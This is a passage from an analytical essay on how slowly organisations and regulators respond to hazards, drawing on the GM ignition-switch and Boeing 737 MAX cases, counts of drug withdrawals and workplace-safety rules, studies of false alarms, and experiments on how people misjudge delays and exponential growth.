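The true number is uncertain. In its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report*, the Center for Auto Safety complains that Valukas ignored 2,004 death and injury reports that GM had filed with regulators on the recalled models. This much larger figure includes every death or injury claim involving the cars, whatever the cause, but the reports show that regulators held raw data on those models for years.

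Some of the deaths would have happened even with a quick recall, so the delay caused fewer deaths than the switch did, though probably not many fewer. Most of the recalled cars were 2003 to 2007 models, and GM had not yet built many of them when the committees met in March 2005.

### The Boeing 737 MAX before the first crash

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push the nose up when the wing meets the air at a steep angle. Boeing compensated with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilts part of the tail to bring the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. If that sensor wrongly reported a steep angle, the software pushed the nose down for up to ten seconds. Pilots could correct this with a switch, but MCAS could start again five seconds later.

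On 29 October 2018, the software activated more than twenty times on Lion Air flight 610 before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The most detailed account of what Boeing and the FAA knew is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, and he called the outcome "catastrophic". The FAA assumed in its guidance that pilots would react within four seconds. Boeing noted the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but it found no record of having told the FAA. Michael Teal, the chief engineer of the 737 MAX programme, told the committee that he first heard of the test in 2020, while preparing for his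 interview.

In June 2016 a Boeing employee asked what would happen if the sensor gave a false reading. A colleague wrongly assured him that MCAS would shut down immediately. The next day another engineer asked whether repeated activations were a safety problem. The reply was "I don't think this is safety", except that a pilot fighting the system could end up with the tail badly out of position. As in GM's handling of the stalls, the writer correctly described how an accident could happen but did not classify the problem as a safety issue.

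According to an inspector general's findings reported by Courthouse News, the FAA engineers responsible for certifying the 737 MAX did not hear about changes to its flight-control system that other government staff knew of from flight tests.

Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the 737 MAX, urged Boeing in the summer of 2018 to halt production because tired, overstretched workers were making mistakes. He wrote to the board in February 2019 and got no reply. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that the production problems he described contributed to either crash. His case is therefore better evidence of how Boeing treated warnings than of whether heeding this one would have saved lives.

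### The FAA's forecast and the decision to keep flying

Boeing and the FAA responded quickly to the Lion Air crash. Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November, and the next day the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots what to do if the tail moves without their command. By then the FAA had also concluded that Boeing would have to redesign MCAS. On 15 November Boeing's safety review board classified the problem as a threat to the aircraft, judging the chance of a catastrophe to be higher than one in a billion flights. The board's slides are in a hearing record from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

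The bulletin and the directive did not mention MCAS, and most pilots had never heard of it. FAA staff had put the name in a draft but removed it because they thought an unfamiliar term might confuse a crew in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told Congress that the omission left pilots without a clear understanding of what the aircraft was doing. She thought the directive's lack of required training was worse. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after many had asked for more information.

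On 3 December FAA staff estimated the remaining risk with the agency's standard method for known defects, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology. Roughly, it multiplies the chance that a part fails by the chance that the failure causes a crash and by the amount of flying the fleet will do. The staff assumed that the fleet would have 4,800 aircraft and a lifetime of thirty years, and that one crew in a hundred would respond wrongly. They expected more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths if Boeing never fixed MCAS, or about one crash every two years. International Business Times reported the lifetime as 45 years, which would mean about one crash every three years.

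Flights continued because the FAA judged the risk low enough for the aircraft to fly until Boeing had updated the software, which the agency expected by July 2019, according to its risk form in the hearing record. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft over thirty years come to one per 9,600 aircraft-years. About 400 aircraft were likely to be flying, on average, in the seven months before the fix, so the chance of a crash in that time was roughly one in forty.

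That result depends heavily on how often crews respond wrongly. If one crew in ten did, the chance of a crash before July would be a little over one in five. If half did, the FAA should have expected at least one crash. The assumed rate of one in a hundred was therefore the most important number in the analysis, but little evidence supported it. According to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), it meant that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly within ten seconds while several alarms went off at once. Boeing's test pilot had failed to do so in a simulator, but the FAA had apparently never received that result. Research from 2016 had found that pilots need 30 to 60 seconds to recover their full mental abilities after being startled.

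The FAA later played down the forecast, saying it had used the analysis to confirm that the directive to pilots was the right decision (Roll Call, *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2019). FAA Administrator Stephen Dickson told Congress that the method was only one aid to experts' judgement and that the agency would never accept a risk of further accidents without acting at once. The FAA had indeed acted before the analysis was finished. But the forecast of 15 crashes already allowed for the directive, so it described the danger that remained after the FAA acted.

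The danger grew as Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes, bringing the fleet to 387. In late November a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that the new software might take "six weeks-ish". On 13 February 2019 an FAA manager and Boeing's chief engineer for the aircraft signed a schedule for the fix. The next day Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, briefed two members of Congress, and the agency described the Lion Air crash as a "one-off". Bahrami later told investigators that he did not know the details of the December forecast.

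Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March, killing all 157 people on board. By 12 March China, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had grounded the 737 MAX. That evening the FAA said its review showed "no systemic performance issues" and gave it no basis for grounding the aircraft. On 13 March Boeing showed the FAA that the two flights had followed similar paths, and that a part from the wreckage was in the position in which MCAS operates. The FAA grounded the fleet that afternoon. The aircraft returned to service in the United States only after the agency approved the redesign in November 2020.

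### An unrecognised hazard and an accepted delay

GM's delay was mostly detection lag as defined here, because the people who could order a recall did not learn that they had a safety problem. Many engineers knew that the cars stalled, but once they had classed the stalling as an annoyance, no deadline applied and nobody had to explain the lack of progress. A company could guard against this by requiring a named person to approve any decision that a stall is not a safety matter, and to reopen that decision when crashes occur.

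A rule of that kind would have done little to protect the passengers on the Ethiopian flight. The FAA recognised the hazard within days, decided on a permanent remedy and set a date for it. The second crash happened during the implementation lag, while Boeing was still writing the software. Aviation regulators routinely let aircraft fly for a limited time with a known defect, and grounding a fleet is expensive, so accepting some delay was not unreasonable in itself. The FAA erred in trusting an untested estimate of how pilots would react when the whole decision depended on it. Without grounding the fleet, it could also have required simulator training on MCAS failures or stopped new aircraft from entering service until the fix was ready.

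Both organisations relied on the person at the controls to make up for the defect. GM's engineers expected drivers to steer a stalled car to safety, and Boeing and the FAA expected pilots to recognise a failure that nobody had described to them. This assumption is tempting because it makes a delay seem to do little harm. It is fairly easy to test by putting ordinary drivers or pilots in a simulator without telling them what will go wrong.

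### The limits of official inquiries

Official inquiries are good at establishing who knew what and when, because they can obtain emails, test results and sworn answers that companies would not otherwise release, but the record still has gaps. Some GM employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any. The FAA would not tell the House committee which senior officials had known about the December forecast. It also declined to discuss the forecast with the National Academies panel that reviewed its risk method, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. A Senate Commerce Committee report said that FAA leaders may have obstructed the inspector general's review of the crashes.

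The investigators had their own loyalties. GM's board hired Valukas, who chaired a law firm that already worked for GM. He found no cover-up, and GM put that conclusion near the top of its press release, which Automotive World carried. His ties to GM don't make the finding wrong, and his account of the company is unflattering. In the 737 MAX case, the two senior Republicans responsible for aviation on the House committee took a milder view than its Democratic staff. In AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing 737*, they argue that the FAA followed its certification process and that the faulty assumptions came to light only later. The Democratic staff accepted that Boeing had complied with the rules, but saw this as evidence that the rules were inadequate.

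Neither case shows how often companies catch such defects in time. These inquiries began only after people had died, and a carmaker that replaces a bad switch after the first complaint does not attract one. GM's engineers may have correctly classed hundreds of other faults as annoyances. They may also have missed more dangerous ones, since Valukas did not examine other changes to parts, as a GM executive acknowledged in WardsAuto's *GM Pledges to Fix Safety 'Failures,' But Questions Remain*. The FAA could help settle the question for aircraft by comparing its past risk forecasts with what happened afterward, including the many cases in which it let a fleet keep flying and no accident followed.

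## What counts across many cases show about late responses and false alarms

Case histories chosen because they ended badly cannot show how long responses usually take. The European Environment Agency's first volume of such histories described the delays only loosely, as "many years or decades, and in some cases over a century". Studies of withdrawn medicines and of workplace safety rules are more informative, because each measured the time between the same two events across a large set of cases.

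### Medicines with reported side effects

Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, searched regulators' databases, World Health Organization lists and reference books for medicines that a company or regulator had taken off the market because of suspected harm. They found 644 withdrawn products and kept 462. The excluded products were mainly herbal, sold over the counter, or withdrawn for commercial reasons. They measured the delay from the year of the earliest published report of the side effect to the year of the medicine's first withdrawal in any country.

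The median time from the first report to the first withdrawal from any market was six years, and the middle half of the cases took between one and fifteen years. For the 286 medicines launched after 1960, the median was three years and the middle half took between zero and eight. At least a quarter of these newer medicines were withdrawn from some market in the same calendar year as the first report, while another quarter stayed on sale everywhere for at least eight years after it.

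Patients had often been taking the medicine for years before anyone published a report of the side effect. The median time from launch to the first published report was eight years, or four for medicines launched after 1960. These years don't count as response lag unless the manufacturer had already seen the side effect in its own trials and not published it.

Side effects were reported sooner for newer medicines, but among medicines launched after 1960, the time from report to withdrawal did not consistently shorten. Medicines whose side effects were reported quickly were not withdrawn any sooner after the report, so better detection alone did not lead to faster decisions. The study included only medicines withdrawn by 2014, so one launched in 2005 could be counted only if it was withdrawn within about nine years. Excluding longer delays should have made withdrawals of recent medicines look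 faster than they were.

Withdrawal is the most drastic response. A regulator may first add a warning to the label or write to doctors, so the interval overstates the time to a first response. It also understates how long many patients remained at risk, because it ends when the first country acts. Only 43 of the 462 medicines were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in just one country. Onakpoya and colleagues found that withdrawals were rarest in Africa and that delays there tended to be longer. Some withdrawn medicines remained on governments' lists of essential drugs, as *Withdrawn medicines included in the essential medicines lists of 136 countries* (2019) documents.

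Some of the withdrawals may have been false alarms. In 71% of cases, the best evidence before the withdrawal was case reports, which describe individual patients and usually have no comparison group. When one country withdraws a medicine and its neighbours keep it, the first may have overreacted or the others may have been slow, and the data don't show which. The data also leave out every medicine that drew worrying reports and stayed on sale, rightly or wrongly.

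### Workplace safety rules

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets safety standards for most American workplaces. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), covers all 58 significant standards that OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010. For each standard, GAO measured the time from OSHA's first public notice that it was working on the standard to its publication of the final rule.

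The 58 standards took an average of seven years and nine months. The median, calculated from GAO's dates, was almost the same, and 16 standards took more than ten years. The slowest, on scaffolds at construction sites, took 19 years. GAO's Revae Moran could find no record of why it took so long, according to Safety+Health's *A delayed process*.

| Cases | Clock starts | Clock stops | Median | Middle half |
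|---|---|---|---|---|
| 462 withdrawn medicines | First published report of the side effect | First withdrawal in any country | 6 years | 1–15 years |
| The 286 of these launched after 1960 | First published report of the side effect | First withdrawal in any country | 3 years | 0–8 years |
| 58 US workplace standards | First public notice of work on the standard | Publication of the final rule | 7.8 years | 4.2–10.7 years |

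The medians for medicines and workplace standards are not directly comparable, because GAO started counting at a much later stage of a hazard. OSHA finished an asbestos standard in 2.6 years, from October 1983 to June 1986, but Merewether and Price had published their survey of British asbestos workers in 1930. GAO measured only the last part of the decision lag, when an agency has already chosen to act and is writing the rule.

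Unfinished standards are missing too. By 2012 OSHA had been working on a rule for silica dust since 1997 and on one for beryllium since 2000. A court later threw out the quickest of the 58 finished standards, a 15-month update of exposure limits, and Congress cancelled an ergonomics rule that had taken eight years.

Officials and outside experts gave GAO three main reasons for the delays: procedures added since 1980, shifting priorities within OSHA, and strict court review. OSHA must show that each rule is technically and economically feasible in every industry it affects. To gather the evidence, its staff visit workplaces, usually only where the employer agrees. They can survey an industry instead, but designing the survey and getting it approved takes at least a year.

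Marchant's account of rulemaking that slows as agencies do more analysis fits these reasons better than it fits the trend. OSHA's standards took an average of 70 months in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s and 91 in the 2000s, so they did not get steadily slower. But OSHA issued only 10 standards in the 2000s, down from 24 in the 1980s and 23 in the 1990s. The added analysis may have reduced how many rules OSHA attempted as well as how quickly it wrote them.

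Congress or a court had set a timetable for nine of the standards. These took 55 months on average, compared with about 100 for the other 49. Deadlines probably help, but the comparison exaggerates their effect because Congress also excused at least three of the nine from some of the usual procedures. Legislators may also prefer to set deadlines for hazards that are well understood.

### Whether true warnings looked different at the time

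Long delays would matter less if most warnings were false. For *Technology and Social Shock* (1977), Edward Lawless and his team listed more than 200 episodes since the Second World War in which news about a technology had alarmed part of the public. They studied 45 in detail, which they meant to be representative but chose without strict criteria. They left out most accidents and workplace dangers.

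In *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), Allan Mazur of Syracuse University re-examined 31 of these cases, all health warnings from 1948 to 1971. With three decades of further evidence, he judged 18 of the warnings true and 13 false. He then looked for features visible at the time that could have distinguished the true warnings from the false ones, such as who raised the alarm, what biases its main backers had and how the press covered it.

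A warning's source was the best predictor of whether it was true. Warnings from scientists doing ordinary research at recognised institutions were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen campaigners. Warnings were also more likely to be true if they did not appear amid other health scares. The amount of press coverage did not predict whether a warning was true, and warnings that journalists or campaigners had hyped were as likely to be true as the rest.

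These clues could help a government decide which warnings to investigate first, but they would be a poor reason to dismiss one. Reviewing the book for the magazine Resources, J. W. Anderson points out that Rachel Carson, who made the case against the pesticide DDT, was a writer without a post at a scientific institution. Her book also appeared soon after public alarms about cranberries and thalidomide. The clues would also have counted against Lucy Deane's warning about asbestos, because she was a government inspector. Mazur could not test his clues on cases like hers because Lawless had left out workplace dangers.

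Thirty-one cases is also a small sample. Even if they had been drawn at random from public warnings, the true share of valid warnings could be between about 40% and 75%. The finding about sources may also be partly circular. Mazur judged the warnings by later scientific knowledge, and much of that knowledge came from the same kinds of institution that he found reliable.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

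Mazur counted a warning as false whether or not anyone acted on it. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume, asked how often governments had regulated a hazard that did not exist. Critics of the precautionary principle, the idea that authorities should act on serious risks before proof is complete, say this happens often. Hansen and Tickner searched the critics' writings, interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that someone had described as needless regulation. Their classification of the cases builds on *Categorizing mistaken false positives in regulation of human and environmental health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007).

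Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had imposed a ban, a label or some other regulatory measure, and later evidence gave scientists at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk was absent. They relied on reviews by international bodies where these existed, then on national reviews, and otherwise on journal articles. Only four cases met both conditions.

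| Hansen and Tickner's classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain, which damaged mountain forests in the eastern United States |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only one of several risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
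| Removing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The 28 real risks include the destruction of the ozone layer, global warming and lung cancer from second-hand smoke, so some critics had evidently used the label "false alarm" very loosely.

Of the four genuine false alarms, swine flu did the most harm. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new influenza virus, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population and asked Congress for $135 million. About 40 million Americans had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme because of a link with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases, including six deaths. The epidemic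 never came, and the programme and the lawsuits that followed cost more than $200 million.

Ford may still have been right to act. The influenza pandemic of 1968 had cost the United States an estimated $3.9 billion in illness, deaths and lost work. By that estimate, spending $135 million made sense if it gave at least a 3.5% chance of preventing a similar loss. How officials acted is easier to criticise. One member of the government's advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. The committee never properly discussed this, although the head of the Center for Disease Control, David Sencer, reportedly rejected it during a break because handing out the vaccine would take too long. He had some reason to worry, since in 1957 only about a quarter of the vaccine had reached people before the main outbreaks. But officials also continued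 the programme after two small studies, one of British volunteers and one of monkeys, suggested that the virus caused only mild illness.

The other three false alarms were less dramatic. In 1977 the United States required a warning label on the sweetener saccharin because it had caused bladder cancer in rats. Most scientists now think the mechanism responsible does not operate in humans. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had extra maize planted in case a leaf disease ruined the harvest again, but the disease did much less damage than the year before. In 1968 the Food and Drug Administration withdrew its permission to sterilise canned bacon with radiation after studies of animals fed irradiated food. It approved no further foods for irradiation until the early 1980s, although international reviews eventually found irradiated food safe.

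### What four out of 88 can and cannot show

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with late responses, and that fear of them should not hold back precautions that the evidence supports. Four out of 88 is less than 5%, but it is a percentage of complaints about regulation, not of all precautionary rules. To find out how often precautionary rules prove needless, researchers would have to start from a list of all such rules, including those nobody complained about.

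Comparing late responses with false alarms requires collecting cases of both in the same way, and no one has done this. Manion and Evan (2001) argue in *Lessons learned from the case studies of technological failure* that people in the industries concerned could have anticipated ten of the paper's twelve cases, but the paper also covers only failures.

The result also depends heavily on the 32 undecided cases. If all 32 proved to be harmless things that governments had regulated, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 36, or 41% of the total. That is an extreme assumption, and some will surely turn out to be real hazards. But many may stay undecided permanently, because it is very hard to show that something does no harm. At the time of the chapter, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans.

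Even careful people classify the same case differently. Hansen and Tickner attribute seven alleged false alarms to Mazur and accept none of them. They judge two to be real risks (mercury in fish and the flavouring monosodium glutamate) and find that two others never led to regulation. In his review, Anderson treats the 1959 cranberry scare over traces of weedkiller as a false alarm, but Hansen and Tickner call it undecided.

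An independent check of Hansen and Tickner's chapter is desirable because the agency that published it openly favours precaution. *More or less precaution?*, another chapter in the same European Environment Agency volume, says that opposition to the precautionary principle comes from "vested interests" and from scientists who insist on very strong evidence. Hansen and Tickner similarly suggest that some companies recruit experts to complain of over-regulation, whether or not a risk is real. They may be right, but a company's motives do not determine whether its product is dangerous.

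The critics' lists have the opposite slant. For 28 of the 88 cases, Hansen and Tickner cite a report by Lieberman and Kwon that its publisher subtitled *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*. Hansen and Tickner published their criteria and the full list, and they accept that other researchers might reach slightly different totals. A fairer test would have people from both sides classify the 88 cases separately and report how often they agreed.

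### The critics' reply

The critics see needless regulation as only part of the harm that precaution does. A false alarm can do harm without any new rule. After a 1998 study of twelve children suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, fewer British parents had their children vaccinated, even though health agencies never stopped recommending the vaccine. Hansen and Tickner leave the case out because no government restricted the vaccine. That is reasonable in a study of regulation, but their count therefore cannot measure the total harm from false alarms.

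Critics also argue that a response to a real risk can make people worse off by creating another. John Graham, for example, says the United States depends on fossil fuels because it stopped building nuclear plants after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Hansen and Tickner counter this example well by noting that utilities had already deferred 122 of 191 planned plants by late 1975, largely because of rising costs and weak demand for electricity.

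A regulator can avoid such a trade-off, as the US Department of Agriculture did with nitrites. Nitrites prevent botulism in cured meat but can form substances that cause cancer. In 1978 the department rejected a ban and instead required producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the harmful reaction. Leftover nitrite in cured meat later fell to about a fifth of its earlier level, without any loss of protection against botulism.

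Other harms of precaution never enter the statistics. *More late lessons from early warnings*, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' comment on the agency's second volume, argues that the benefits and harms of the path a society takes displace others that might have occurred. If a company abandons a useful medicine after an early scare, nobody can identify the patients it would have helped. *Public perception of risk* notes that people who avoid something they fear also never learn whether the fear was justified. A substance that leaves the market attracts less research. Saccharin stayed on sale and scientists kept testing it, which is partly why we now know the alarm was false.

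The records of late responses also have gaps. Lawless chose his cases from the news, so he would have missed warnings like those at GM and Boeing if they had stayed inside the companies. Some hazards must also have done harm that nobody has yet traced to them. Some late responses and some false alarms are missing from the records, and there is no good way to tell which group has more missing cases.

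### How much earlier to act

Hansen and Tickner say there are few false alarms because regulators concentrate on avoiding needless rules and demand strong evidence. This explanation weakens their own conclusion. If regulators seldom act on weak evidence, the count of false alarms cannot show how many there would be if they did. As a rough guide, a government that had acted on all 31 warnings in Mazur's cases would have been wrong 13 times, or about four times in ten.

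A smaller change, such as regulators asking for slightly less proof, would be less risky because the additional hazards they acted on would be almost as well documented as those they already regulate. If few existing rules were based on false alarms, few of the new ones should be. The counts therefore give some support to acting a little sooner on hazards that scientists have already studied, but not to acting on every alarm in the news.

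Hansen and Tickner argue that authorities can catch needless regulation quickly, which would limit the harm from any extra false alarms. It was clear within one winter that no swine flu epidemic was coming. But the freeze on approving irradiated foods lasted about fifteen years. The Department of Agriculture estimated that the benefits of irradiation would probably have been more than twice its costs, though cleaner food processing might have achieved some of the same gains. Hansen and Tickner recommend building a review into every precautionary decision. A review after five years could have shortened the freeze, but it would have come too late for the people the swine flu vaccine had harmed.

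## Experiments and exercises on how people handle delay

Many participants in laboratory experiments misjudge how long an action takes to work, how a quantity builds up, or how fast it grows. They make these errors even though nobody in the experiments hides a danger or earns money by waiting, whereas the companies that sold asbestos and leaded petrol profited from delay and sometimes suppressed evidence.

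### Orders already in the pipeline

Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, studied the Beer Distribution Game, a board game that MIT developed to teach management students. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they fill the orders they receive and order more beer from the next player up the chain. The beer takes at least three or four weeks to arrive. Each week, a case in stock costs 50 cents and a case owed to a customer costs a dollar. Players know these costs and their own stock, but they may not communicate, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Everyone puts a dollar into a pot for the team with the lowest costs.

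Customers buy four cases a week until week 5, when they switch to eight for the rest of the game. That change set off large swings in every game Sterman analysed. On average, retailers' orders peaked in week 16 and factories' orders peaked in week 20, at 32 cases a week, four times what customers were buying. The typical player owed 35 cases at the worst point and a few weeks later had 40 in stock. Teams' costs averaged ten times those of a simple ordering rule that used the same limited information.

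Sterman had records from 192 players in 48 games, but he kept only the 44 players whose games were free of serious bookkeeping errors. The most expensive games tended to have more errors, so the remaining players were probably slightly better than average. They ranged from undergraduates to senior executives of a computer company.

To find out what went wrong, Sterman fitted each player's decisions to a formula:

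orders = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × beer on order)

Here α is the share of a shortfall that the player tries to correct each week, and β is the share of the beer already on order that the player takes into account. A player with a β of 0 forgets each order until it arrives. The average β was 0.34, and only five of the 44 players counted more than two-thirds of the beer on order. Sterman compares this mistake to a hungry diner ordering another dinner every time the waiter passes, until the first one comes.

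The factory manager on one team, Grizzly, ignored beer already on order (β = 0) and ordered about two-thirds of the shortfall three weeks in a row before any of the new beer arrived. The orders peaked at 50 cases a week, although the distributor never asked for more than 20, and the factory ended up with 69 cases in stock. On another team, Suds, the distributor's orders reached 50, but the factory manager counted everything on order and cut back before the backlog peaked, because enough beer was already on its way.

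The swings can occur even when players know how likely each level of customer demand is. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory*, found this in a similar game that also removed the usual operational reasons for uneven ordering. Orders still varied more at each step away from the customer.

Most of Sterman's players blamed the customers. When he asked them to sketch what customers had bought, the majority drew purchases rising to between 12 and 40 cases and then collapsing, and some refused to believe the true figures. Many thought that better forecasts would have helped them. Sterman replies that even a perfect forecast will not help a manager who ignores what is already on order. Similarly, better warnings would do little for a government that misjudges its own implementation lag.

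The game is better evidence of overreaction than of lateness. But people who lose track of the delay between an action and its effect can either add new measures before the first ones have had time to work or wait too long to act because they expect a measure to work at once. Sterman doubts that real managers forget their own orders, and thinks the problem arises in markets where firms cannot see what their rivals have ordered. Several agencies responding to the same hazard could have the same difficulty.

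### Judging what accumulates

Experiments on climate change come closer to explaining why people wait. Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2007), in *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change*, tested graduate students at MIT on how greenhouse gases build up in the air. Emissions were then about twice as high as natural removal, so the concentration would keep rising, even while emissions fell, until they were no higher than removal. Most of the students believed the concentration could level off while emissions stayed above removal. Sterman and Booth Sweeney compare this to believing a bath will never overflow even though the tap runs faster than the drain.

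Suppose emissions are 10 units a year and removal is 5. If emissions fall by a tenth every year and removal stays the same, the concentration keeps rising for six more years. Someone who expects it to fall as soon as emissions do will start the cuts too late.

Dutt and Gonzalez (2011) attribute such errors to a mental shortcut: people assume that a total follows the same pattern as the flow into it. If emissions level off, they expect the concentration to level off too. Technical training does not seem to prevent this mistake. Students of business, engineering, medicine and the humanities have generally done poorly on similar tasks.

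The same confusion could affect judgements about faulty products. GM's stronger ignition switch, for example, stopped the number of defective cars from growing but did not reduce it.

Sterman and Booth Sweeney cite surveys in which most Americans considered climate change a serious risk but thought large cuts in emissions could wait for more evidence of harm. The two researchers suggest that people think this more because they misunderstand the delay than because they are impatient or doubt the science. That is plausible, but the experiments establish only that people misunderstand the delay. A person who answers the bathtub question correctly may still prefer to wait, for example because cutting emissions might become cheaper.

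### Underestimating exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in each period, as an epidemic may in its early weeks. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria's 1975 experiment is the best-known study of how people judge such growth. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of its participants estimated less than half the correct figure, and two-thirds estimated less than a tenth of it.

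*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977), a follow-up, includes an example that shows how such large errors arise. An index stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in 1971 to 1975. It is growing about 2.7-fold a year, so it should reach 22,026 in 1980. In the 1975 experiment, most people's answers reflected only about a fifth of the exponent, the number that sets the rate of growth. Someone who made that mistake here would expect growth of 22% a year and predict about 400. With graphs, people used about a twenty-fifth of the exponent, which would give a prediction of about 180.

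These figures need some caution because Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 study "seriously flawed" and warns researchers against repeating its results without checking them. The general finding does not depend on that study, since later experiments measured the error again. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people and found that they extended straight-line trends accurately, so the difficulty is not with forecasting in general.

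In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked Americans to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. On average, participants underestimated the growth by 45.7%. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. They thought the outbreak was growing at a steady pace, not that it was small, and steady growth would make a few days' delay seem fairly harmless.

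Delay also seems less harmful when people underestimate what early action can prevent. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) asked people about a spreading disease, giving one group daily growth rates and another doubling times. Each question had 102 to 116 respondents per group.

| Question | Correct answer | Median answer from growth rates | Median answer from doubling times |
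|---|---|---|---|
| Cases if growth is slow (9% a day, or doubling every 8 days) | About 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Cases if growth is fast (26% a day, or doubling every 3 days) | About 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Cases avoided by slowing fast growth to slow growth | About 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |

People did worst on the last question, which bears most directly on response lag. In the group given growth rates, 94% underestimated the benefit of slowing the disease, compared with 87% in the group given doubling times.

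Waiting for more data may not correct people's errors in predicting exponential growth. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978), Wagenaar and Timmers found that people predicted no better when they had seen more of the series. More data can still show whether a hazard is real, but officials who judge its growth by eye may misjudge it as badly as before.

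### Corrections that helped

Several simple changes in how the numbers were presented helped. One was to give people doubling times, as the table shows, though two-thirds of those who received them still underestimated fast growth.

Timmers and Wagenaar tried presenting a growing problem as a shrinking quantity. A rising crime rate, for instance, becomes a falling average time between crimes. They showed falling series to 35 students in Utrecht. Those who had to predict a later value typically took more than half of the exponent into account, and the best quarter answered about correctly. The improvement was smaller in a second group of students, who judged graphs.

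In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, Hutzler and colleagues (2021) asked 122 people to predict the growth of an epidemic from graphs. People who saw ordinary graphs made predictions that were far too low, especially when the epidemic was further advanced. Predictions were close to correct when the graphs used a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same amount, so exponential growth appears as a straight line.

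Lammers and colleagues also tested whether a correction changes what people want done. In one experiment, some participants first read three sentences explaining that the number of cases doubled every three days. In another, everyone knew the doubling time and had to predict the number of cases after 15 days, when five doublings would have produced a 32-fold increase. Participants who made a guess for every third day along the way gave final estimates 173% higher than those who guessed the final number directly.

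In both experiments, the people who had help also supported social distancing more strongly. If the help had no real effect, a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in fifty. But the result concerns opinions during a frightening month, and other researchers have found that explaining the error does not always reduce it. Working through the growth one doubling at a time still seems worth including in any official briefing, since it takes only a few minutes.

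### From students to officials

Most of these participants were students or people recruited online, and they had little time or help. Timmers and Wagenaar gave students 30 seconds for each numerical problem and told them not to use formal mathematics, whereas a health ministry can ask an analyst with a spreadsheet. Intuition probably matters more before that, when a minister decides whether a small number deserves an analyst's attention, and later, when the public decides whether to support the response.

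These experiments generally count any answer below the formula's as a mistake, but real growth eventually slows, and some hazards never grow. An official who predicted less swine flu in 1976 than the early signs suggested would have been right. The experiments also don't show how much of the lag over asbestos or the GM switch came from such errors, because those cases also involved hidden evidence and financial interests.

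Crisis exercises are more like a real emergency than laboratory experiments are. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI, players act for governments and AI companies. The American research organisation RAND has also run exercises on AI crises. But people who expect a crisis usually write the scenarios, and without a comparison group it is hard to tell whether players hesitated because of the situation, the script or one another. Organisers could add a comparison group, as laboratory experiments do, by giving two groups the same emergency and showing only one of them a running list of the measures already ordered and when each will take effect.

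## Theory: when acting early pays and when waiting does

An official who understands exponential growth still has to decide how much a faster response is worth. Economists have modelled the choice between acting early and waiting, first for pollution and more recently for AI. They reach opposite conclusions, mostly because they make different assumptions about which mistakes a society can undo.

### The cost of delay

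If the number of people exposed to a hazard stays the same, the expected harm during the response lag is simple to work out:

harm = yearly rate of harm per person × people exposed × lag in years

If a product injures 20 people a year, a lag of a year and a half means 30 injuries (these figures are invented).

Now suppose that exposure doubles every T years. After t years it is 2^(t/T) times its starting level, and so is the yearly harm, which began at h. Adding up the harm over a lag of L years gives:

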